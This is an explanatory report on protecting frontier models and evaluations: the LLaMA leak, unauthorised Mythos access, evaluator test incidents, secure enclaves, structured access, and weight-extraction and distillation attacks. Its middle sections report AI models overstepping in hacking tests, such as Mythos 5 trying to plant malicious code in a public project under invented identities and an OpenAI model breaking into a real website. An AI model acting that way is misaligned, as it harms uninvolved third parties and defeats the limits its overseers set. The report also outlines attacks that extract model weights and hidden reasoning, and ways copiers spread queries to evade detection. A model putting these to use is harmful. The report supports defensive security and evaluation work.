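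In September 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, defended open release before the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023). He argued that sharing models makes the technology progress faster and more securely, but accepted that not every model should be open. By then Meta had released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for both commercial use and research.

The leak therefore hurt Meta less than it would have hurt most developers, because Meta soon gave away a newer model. A company whose weights could do serious damage would not have that consolation. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all". It was still relatively closed to the public, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

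### Who was supposed to have Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and let carefully chosen outsiders use it without giving them the weights. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it admitted a group of launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations. The aim was to give defenders time to fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

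Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that Bloomberg relied on documentation and a person familiar with the matter.

According to Bloomberg, the group met in a Discord channel and collected information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. The group used this person's credentials and worked out the model's web address using data from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

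Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the group could use Mythos in April. The claims about how the group got in and what else it could reach are less well supported. They seem to rest largely on a source who, according to Gizmodo, claimed to be a member of the group, and people who hunt for secret models as a hobby may exaggerate what they have found.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors' environments, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The statement did not confirm who the users were, how long they had had access or what they had done. Anthropic does not appear to have published the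 outcome of its investigation.

### Why nobody seems to have noticed

The group's use of Mythos became public through a journalist, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had already found it in its logs. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic might have known and been monitoring the group, but a company that found outsiders using its most restricted model would more likely have cut off their access.

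The group may have escaped notice because of how it used the model. Its members reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract attention, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes their use as harmless. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests would not have flagged theirs, because the problem was who was making them. Catching the group would have required noticing that the contractor's account was being used for work unrelated to the contract, or by several people. Comparing account activity with job requirements could also have exposed Teixeira.

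The group could query the model, but no report says it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access by cancelling the credentials, whereas Meta could not end access to LLaMA after it leaked. Cancelling the credentials would not erase answers the group had already saved. Those answers hardly matter if the members were only playing with the model. But Anthropic had reported that Mythos could write working attacks on widely used software, and a more hostile group could have collected many such attacks in two weeks.

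### A contractor outside the selected group

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. Giving that many people access does make a leak likely, but this one reportedly came through a contractor that tested models for Anthropic, so Anthropic's careful choice of companies for Project Glasswing did not prevent it.

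Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model if a random online forum could, but the group's success does not show that. The group reportedly had a contractor's login, so its success suggests only that getting in was easy for someone with one.

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, blamed access controls, which he told SiliconANGLE are "a policy, not an architecture". That is too sweeping, because a server can refuse to open a model to any account that doesn't need it, which is a technical control as well as a policy. If Bloomberg's report is right, the contractor's credentials worked on Mythos once the group had found the address. Either the contractor was supposed to have access to Mythos, or the account could open more than the contractor's work required and only the unpublished address protected the model.

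Anthropic or the vendor could have addressed the second case simply by limiting the account to the models the contractor was testing. The first case is harder to address because an evaluator who legitimately needs a model can always let a friend use it, although tying the login to one device would make sharing less convenient and easier to detect.

### Trusted evaluators and connected test environments

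On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had acted on the public internet during hacking tests run by two outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a security company called Irregular. OpenAI did not accuse either evaluator of misusing its access. These tests were separate from the incident at Hugging Face, which took place during OpenAI's own testing.

AISI asked models to break into simulated networks. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and let them download tools from the internet, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into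 a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

These figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The difference is a poor guide to how the two models compare, because the runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used, and the run in which GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped involved an access token that another developer's model had left in public. A few early decisions may therefore account for much of the total.

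Irregular told the models in its tests that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave them one. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, but its audit was still under way.

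After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

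The January incident went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about seven months because nobody had a reason to read the transcripts. The company's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but not the relevant ones. It later widened the search to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. AISI caught its incident three days after the tests began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI still identified its lack of test-specific monitoring as a weakness, because such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

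### How much of the fault was the model's

The test environments made these incidents possible but do not fully explain them. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had also never told the models what internet use was allowed. Yet some models overstepped even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

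An evaluator cannot retrain the model it is testing, and often runs tests to discover such faults, but it can fix the test environment. AISI now plans to grant internet access only where staff can justify it, to restrict which connections a model can make, and to watch tests as they run. However, a model cut off from the internet may do worse than a real attacker would, so the test could understate the danger. AISI hopes that finer restrictions will keep most of the realism.

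Developers' trust in AISI also made the tests riskier, because it allowed AISI to switch off the filters. That was reasonable, since the test would have been much less informative with them on. But the developers trusted AISI because of its staff and record, and honest staff were no substitute for filters meant to restrain the model. OpenAI has said it will review how it handles requests for internet access and reduced safeguards, and what it expects of evaluators on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test.

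### What better vetting could have prevented

| Incident | Main cause | What nobody could take back | Could better vetting have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Defection, probably by an approved recipient | The weights | Perhaps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Credential misuse, apparently with a contractor's help | Answers the group had saved | Perhaps |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | Model action, with internet access that AISI had allowed | Contact with real people and services | No |
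| Irregular's test, 2026 | Accident, then model action | The break-in at a real website | No, if vetting covers only people |

The LLaMA leak looks like defection by an approved person, because the torrent contained a link that Meta had sent to that person. But someone could have stolen the link or applied under a false name. Better vetting would have caught a false name fairly easily. Meta could also have required a university or employer to sign for each applicant, which might have deterred someone acting on impulse.

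A leaker who believed that models should be public would have been much harder to screen out. Presser openly said they should be, and many honest researchers agreed. As in Snowden's case, screening for that opinion would have excluded far more honest people than leakers. Giving researchers access through an interface would have kept all of them from obtaining the weights.

In the Mythos case, a background check might have revealed that the contractor's employee belonged to a group that hunts for unreleased models, which is a far more relevant warning sign than debt. But the employee could have left this out, as Ivins left his psychiatric history off his forms, and Anthropic may have depended on the contractor to ask. Vetting could not have screened the group's other members, because they never applied for access. Restricting the account would have worked against them whether or not the employee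 was honest.

Vetting the staff of AISI and Irregular would not have prevented what happened in their tests, since nobody there is known to have acted in bad faith. A developer could instead inspect the environment where its model will run. A technician could have found the fault in Irregular's test environment beforehand by trying to open an outside website from inside it.

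## Secure enclaves: testing a model without holding its weights

Meta sent researchers LLaMA's weights as a download and could not recover them after one copy leaked. A secure enclave would let researchers compute with a model's weights without holding a copy. An enclave is a part of a processor that the hardware seals off, so even the machine's operator should not be able to read its contents. The developer loads a model into the enclave, an outside evaluator loads a test, and the enclave releases only the results that both sides agreed on.

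Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. Anyone who tests a closed model through the developer's ordinary interface sends the developer every question in plain text. If those questions later end up in training data, even by accident, the model may score well because it has already seen them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models and reports that roughly half showed strong signs of such leakage. Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

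An ordinary interface already keeps the weights on the developer's servers, so when a test only sends prompts, an enclave mainly protects the evaluators' questions. An enclave does more to protect the weights when evaluators run their own code on the model's internals.

### How an enclave works

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

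An outsider needs attestation, which is cryptographic proof of which code is running, because encryption does not show what the software inside the enclave will do with their data. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, and the outsider compares them with the ones they expect. The report must also contain a fresh random number supplied by the outsider, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

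A matching hash is useful only if the outsider knows which software produces it. Ideally, all the software is open source and every build of it is identical. Anyone can then rebuild it and check the hash, and a single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

The setup described so far protects one customer from a cloud company. Testing a model involves two parties, who also want protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain how this works with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each checks that the enclave is running that program before sending a balance.

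A model evaluation follows the same pattern:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave, usually on a cloud server. Whoever starts it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side checks the attestation report.
3. If their code has to fit together, each side supplies a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
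4. Each side sends its code and its secret files over an encrypted connection. The developer can hold back the key that decrypts the weights until the enclave has passed the check, a sequence that Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the code, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose beforehand, and shuts down.

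Code review is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can send data over a network. The evaluator can then approve code they cannot fully read, because the hidden parts cannot send the evaluator's questions anywhere.

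Zero-knowledge proofs could give some of the same assurance without special chips. They use mathematics to show that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the model secret. But they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Enclaves are fast enough to use now, but they require trust in the hardware.

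### What each side still has to trust

Trask and colleagues say that enclaves still require some trust. In their account, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. Both sides also have to trust the chip's lowest layers of software, which are closed source and which only the manufacturer can rebuild. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot alter them to target one victim.

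The developer also has to trust its own reviewers, because if they approve evaluation code that copies weights into the results, the enclave will run it.

The evaluator also needs to know whether the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. Attestation can show that the enclave's weights have a certain fingerprint. To confirm that the developer's commercial service runs the same weights, the evaluator would need a matching fingerprint from that service. Without one, the evaluator would have to take the developer's word for it.

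### Three pilots

Organisations have published three main trials of this approach on language models. Only one of them reached a model's internals.

| Pilot | Model | Hardware | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, as a stand-in | NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Prompts only | Process worked, with no real secrets at stake |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, June 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Eight NVIDIA H200s | Internals (activations) | Ran 33–38% slower than outside an enclave |
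| AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with Google, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud | Prompts only | Tests completed, no score published |

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran the 2024 pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, an old model anyone can download, instead of an Anthropic model, and used five rows of a public biology dataset instead of AISI's confidential questions. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

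In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed one computation, which took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. They said the process showed them too much technical detail, and that they would have liked something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

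Half an hour is short for an agreement between two organisations, but the test was tiny and put nothing valuable at risk. It used GPT-2, which a company lawyer has little reason to object to.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The 2026 pilot with Google involved real secrets on both sides. One tester was AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. It tested the model with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium. No model had processed these prompts before, and they cover subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

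AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Nobody published a score, so the public learned nothing from the pilot about how safe the model is. The pilot did show that two organisations with something to lose would agree to the procedure.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google, says that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim. The project team could not rewrite Gemini's software using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code that handled its prompts. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report,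 and the machine was in Google's cloud.

AVERI therefore had to trust Google in several ways, even though the enclave was mainly meant to protect AVERI's prompts from Google. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. That was sensible if it was mainly worried about accidents, such as logged prompts ending up in a training set, because the enclave makes such accidents much less likely. It would have been a poor choice for an evaluator who thought Google might deliberately try to read the prompts.

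The pilot also provides little evidence about larger models. Flash-Lite, which Google has called the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family, fitted on a single chip. Trask and colleagues say the next step is to use clusters of connected chips, since frontier models are growing past a trillion weights. They put the loss of speed at less than 5%, but this is NVIDIA's figure for its own chip and was not measured in the pilot.

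They say most of the work is in legal agreements and code review, as in 2024. This work will matter more as audits become routine. MINT Research reports that Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028. The US standards agency, NIST, has also agreed to work with OpenMined on secure evaluations and to use what it learns to develop voluntary standards.

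### Capturing activations inside an enclave

Neither prompt-only pilot gave evaluators the access to activations that Apollo Research wants them to have. Trask and colleagues themselves list reading and steering activations among the reasons evaluators ask for weights.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, designed a system for this kind of work and tested part of it with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's blog, describes the design. An evaluator could record and steer activations, take gradients with respect to the input, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each word. Other controls would restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave.

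The test used vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from AISI. According to *vLLM-Lens*, a researcher adds an option to an ordinary request, and the tool either copies out the activations or adds a chosen pattern to them. The model was GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, so the test showed that the method works on a large model. GLM-5.1 is also open-weight, so no developer had to risk a secret model.

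Running in an enclave made this work 33% to 38% slower, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. An enclave encrypts the link between the processor and the graphics chip, which adds a small delay to each instruction the processor sends. Producing one word or word fragment takes hundreds of instructions. To save time, the software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The tool that captures activations cannot work during a replay, so the processor has to send every instruction individually, with a delay each time.

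McCann-Sayles and Verma confirmed this by switching off the recordings without using the tool. The enclave then slowed the model by 33%, nearly the whole effect. They suggest switching off the recordings only for the layers under study, which should reduce the delay.

Their timings also show a larger slowdown that has nothing to do with enclaves. To separate the causes, they timed a task on another model. Outside an enclave, the task took 0.445 seconds in normal operation and 1.567 seconds with the tool attached. Inside an enclave, with the tool, it took 2.168 seconds. Capturing activations made the task about three and a half times slower, and the enclave raised that to almost five times. An evaluator who can accept the slowdown from capturing activations can probably accept the enclave's as well.

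The blog post is a vendor's account of its own product, though its figures are detailed and not especially flattering. A more formal proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presents a similar design and describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for use, but says the layer that would give evaluators selected signals from inside the model still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist.

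### Attacks on the hardware

Someone who controls the machine may be able to break an enclave's protection alone, so an attack may not require a cloud company and a chip maker to collude. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), concluded that enclaves are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and noted that the technology lacks security certifications. ANSSI still considered enclaves a worthwhile extra layer of defence, because they make attacks from the host machine harder.

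The effect of a physical attack depends on who holds the machine. If it is in the developer's data centre, an outside evaluator cannot physically reach the memory, so an attack threatens the evaluator's questions much more than the developer's weights. If it belongs to the evaluator or a third company, the weights are at risk. A leak of the weights is worse because it cannot be undone, while an evaluator can write new questions if a leak ruins the benchmark. For a dangerous model, that is a good reason to keep the machine with the developer and accept weaker protection for the questions.

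Some attacks use side channels and need no physical contact. A side channel is an indirect signal, such as how long a calculation takes, that reveals something about secret data. According to the paper on the 2024 pilot, larger clusters would create more of these signals, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model's design.

Enclaves can also have ordinary software flaws. *Securing the Unseen* (Cohen and Eads, 2023) describes reviews of AMD's and Intel's enclaves that found more than 30 vulnerabilities and confirmed issues. The chip makers cooperated and opened their source code, so the reviews are also evidence that scrutiny improves the product. But a valid fingerprint shows only that the expected software is running, and that software may still have vulnerabilities. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024)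 makes the same point about vulnerabilities and deliberate backdoors.

Relying on chip makers also limits where a developer can use enclaves. All three pilots ran on NVIDIA chips. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not support enclaves as of an October 2025 workshop, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A developer whose model runs on unsupported chips can adapt it to other chips or, as a white paper from Anthropic describes, connect an enclave on the main processor to an AI chip that lacks one.

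Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also confine a dangerous model. They suggest that if the model tampered with its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the system would halt. This seems optimistic, because they describe the system as taking fingerprints when software loads, so it might miss changes the model made in memory afterwards. Also, the models that reached real computers during AISI's tests used internet access that the evaluators had given them, which would not have changed any fingerprint. An enclave with no internet connection would have been a far more effective safeguard.

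### What the results can give away

An enclave releases whatever the two sides approved, including anything they approved by mistake. The list of permitted functions stops hidden code from opening a network connection, but it doesn't stop that code from using a few permitted additions and multiplications to copy a weight into a test score.

The size of the results limits how much data could escape this way. If a test returns 1,000 scores of four bytes each, it releases 4 kilobytes. Even if every score were stolen data, copying a one-terabyte model would take 250 million tests. Activations are much larger. If a layer produces 8,000 numbers of two bytes each for every word fragment, recording that one layer over 100,000 fragments yields 1.6 gigabytes. Casper and colleagues' warning that users might reconstruct the weights applies here too, wherever the calculation took place.

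An evaluator can often avoid taking raw activations out of the enclave. To test for lying, for example, they could train the small classifier inside the enclave and export only its accuracy score. The developer would then check a few numbers instead of gigabytes of activations. But the evaluator could not later search the activations for something they had not thought of at the time.

Reporting results can also expose the evaluator's secret questions. A developer that learns only that its model failed 12% of the questions about self-harm has little idea what to fix, so it will want examples, and each example uses up a secret question. Evaluators can disclose a few questions and hold back most of the set, or write new questions that show the same fault, but they cannot give the developer full detail and keep every question secret.

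### When the next step is not known

The procedure suits tests designed in advance. A benchmark has fixed questions and grading rules, so two organisations can review it once and run it many times.

Much research on a model's internals is less orderly. A researcher notices an odd pattern in one layer, changes it to see what happens, and chooses the next experiment based on the result. If each experiment needed the 27 minutes of discussion that the 2024 pilot took, 20 small experiments would take nine hours of meetings, with people from both organisations present throughout. Reviewers would get faster with practice, but they might also start approving requests without reading them.

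Researchers can debug their code on a mock model, but it will not contain the unexpected behaviour they are looking for in the real model.

A better solution is to approve a set of tools instead of each experiment. The two sides could review the functions for recording and steering activations once and agree on what may leave the enclave. The researcher could then use those functions in any order. Pour Demain's design tends toward this approach. Researchers could explore a good deal without further meetings, but anyone who invented a new method would still have to wait for approval, and investigating an unfamiliar model often requires new methods.

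### A developer that cannot see the questions

Keeping the evaluator's prompts private creates a risk for the developer that better hardware would not remove. If the developer cannot read the prompts, a dishonest evaluator with access to a model that no longer refuses could ask it for working cyberattacks and keep the answers. In the Gemini pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the answers from its test. That was harmless with a small model that the public could already use, but it would be a serious concession with a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

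Enclaves reduce the damage an insider could do by stealing weights, but keeping prompts secret from the developer makes other misuse harder to detect. A developer that agrees to this secrecy has to rely more on vetting the evaluator. It can also require that grading software run inside the enclave and release only the grades, at least for the most dangerous subjects. Human graders then could not read the answers and catch mistakes made by the software.

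The two sides could instead keep an encrypted record of every prompt and answer that can be opened only with the consent of both, or of an agreed third party. The questions would normally stay secret, but an evaluator who misused the model would know that someone might eventually read the record.

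## Query logging, structured access and output limits

Secure enclaves are still rare. In most outside testing, the developer runs the model on its ordinary servers, and researchers use it through an interface that exposes selected functions but not the weights. This is called structured access. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early account of the approach from GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, suggests special logins that would show researchers more of a model than paying customers see. The developer can also log every query and cap how much data leaves its servers.

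### What researchers need from an interface

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated which functions such an interface should include. They listed 19 forms of access, checked 66 published safety papers to see which forms were used, and interviewed 12 researchers.

The access researchers needed differed widely by field. Evaluators could do much of their work by sending large numbers of prompts. Almost three-quarters of the papers on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, involved fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, wanted to read and change activations. None of the 44 alignment and interpretability papers relied on a developer's interface alone. They mostly used open models or ones built by the researchers' own organisations.

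Seven interviewees, all academics, said that their access to models largely determined which projects they took on. Open models were not always a substitute. One researcher wanted to study how a model keeps track of what x and y stand for, but the best open models of the time did this poorly. Others lacked basic facts about the models they were testing. One had attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had received no such training.

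| Function | What researchers use it for | Who offered it in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Control over how the model picks words | Seeing the full range of its behaviour | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in basic form |
| Word probabilities | Measuring error and testing robustness | OpenAI, for the five likeliest words or fragments |
| Fine-tuning | Alignment work, and finding abilities that prompts miss | OpenAI, for base GPT-3 models only |
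| Families of related models | Finding what causes an ability | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Details of size and training | Explaining results | None of the three |
| Reading or changing internals | Interpretability | None of the three |

Bucknall and Trager recommended everything in the table except the last row, internals, because these were sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. They also asked developers to keep old model versions available so that others could repeat experiments.

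Nobody appears to have published a matching list for 2026, but other documents cover parts of it. Anthropic sells a range of models, and in October 2026 it still offered Opus 5 alongside its successor, Opus 5.5, so researchers get something like a model family and, at least for a while, old versions. At the start of 2026, outside evaluators still had no known white-box access to closed models. Researchers have to check what access to word probabilities and fine-tuning each developer allows on each model.

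An interface could offer more than this without displaying any internals. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing their values, or switch off part of a model without knowing what it contains. One interviewee thought this would be enough to map where some kinds of processing happen. Another objected that it would still reveal the number and size of the model's components, though most developers would presumably accept that leak more readily than the loss of the weights.

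### Blocking, detecting and attributing misuse

A query log typically records each prompt and answer, along with the time and the account. The developer may also keep the network address a request came from and the customer's payment method. There are too many records for people to read them all, so software has to screen them first, and staff investigate what it flags.

Blocking means refusing a request before the model answers it. The software has to classify the request within moments, often from a single conversation. Detection means noticing misuse during or after the event, and it can draw on thousands of requests that look harmless individually. Attribution means establishing who was responsible, which depends more on users' identities than on what they asked.

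A log can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. Records of what Jack Teixeira had read helped the FBI attribute the leak, but nobody had used them to detect it. How much this matters depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If a researcher can copy the weights in an afternoon, a reviewer who notices the next morning is too late. Imitating a model through its answers can take millions of queries, so a reviewer who spots the pattern after a week can still prevent most of the copying.

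### One layer for $12

Some of a model's weights can leak through its outputs even if the weights are kept on a server. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) tested for such leaks on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, using only queries that any customer could send.

A model's width is the number of activations that enter its last layer, and it is a rough guide to the model's overall size. Carlini and colleagues worked out the width of all five models, and OpenAI confirmed the results. They also copied the last layer of the two cheapest models. For the other three, they only estimated the cost of copying it, to protect the models' weights.

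| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The copies were nearly identical to the real layers, apart from a mathematical transformation that could not be determined from the queries. All the other layers stayed secret, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract them. The last layer is a small part of a model and cannot run on its own. In the largest LLaMA model, whose design is public, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total.

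The experiment is fairly reassuring about the risk of someone stealing an entire model through an interface, but less so about whether developers can tell in advance which functions are safe. For ordinary commercial reasons, OpenAI and Google had offered the settings that made the extraction possible. A second research group independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so a thief could have found it too.

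Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing and deleted the data they had extracted. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the extraction or make it more expensive. Such changes can hurt research, because the extraction relied on two kinds of access that Bucknall and Trager's report had recommended five months earlier: seeing word probabilities and influencing how the model picks words. One option was to stop customers from using two of the settings together, which would have made the extraction about ten times more expensive. Extracting babbage's last layer would then cost $120, which would stop hobbyists but do little to stop a rival company. A developer could instead limit the riskiest settings to researchers whose identity it has checked.

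Query logs might also have revealed the extraction, since copying even ada's last layer took millions of queries. But a thief can spread the queries over many accounts. To detect this, the developer would have to pool every customer's queries and search them together, which Carlini and colleagues warn could seriously threaten privacy. They add that earlier detectors of this kind often failed against people trying to evade them.

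### Copying abilities instead of weights

A competitor may be able to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model usually breaks the terms of service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Together, they had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Resellers ran many of the accounts and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

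Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing logs across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still copying, and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch. Detection was still only a partial success, since MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges.

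Only Anthropic holds the full logs, so outsiders cannot check most of its account. The company also has an interest in the accusations, because it competes with the accused firms and used the same post to argue for export controls on AI chips, which it already supported. But it reported that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms, and in September the US government made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and dates the copying to late 2024 or earlier. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' records.

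The reported scale has grown. Later in 2026 Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Copiers have also started targeting the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which developers now often hide or summarise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, under way by early July 2026, to extract this reasoning. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing text it was supposed to withhold, without breaking into any database.

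Hidden reasoning is valuable to a copier. Models that Anthropic trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding test, while those trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%, as 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article. Developers have therefore put much of their effort into blocking copiers. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. O’Shei reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Copiers will look for methods that those tests did not include, but the improvement is large.

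### When an evaluator looks like a copier

These defences also make some safety research harder. One of Anthropic's new rules stops customers from editing the earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's reasoning. It began with new accounts and covers every account on the latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that such editing has legitimate uses and offers alternatives for some of them. Outside researchers may now need special permission to change what a model was told and see how its reasoning changes. O’Shei objects that customers also need to see a model's reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an automated task is going wrong.

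The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warned of a growing gap between what a developer's employees can do with a model and what outside safety researchers can do with it. Hiding the model's reasoning from everyone outside the company widens that gap, even though the restriction was aimed at competitors.

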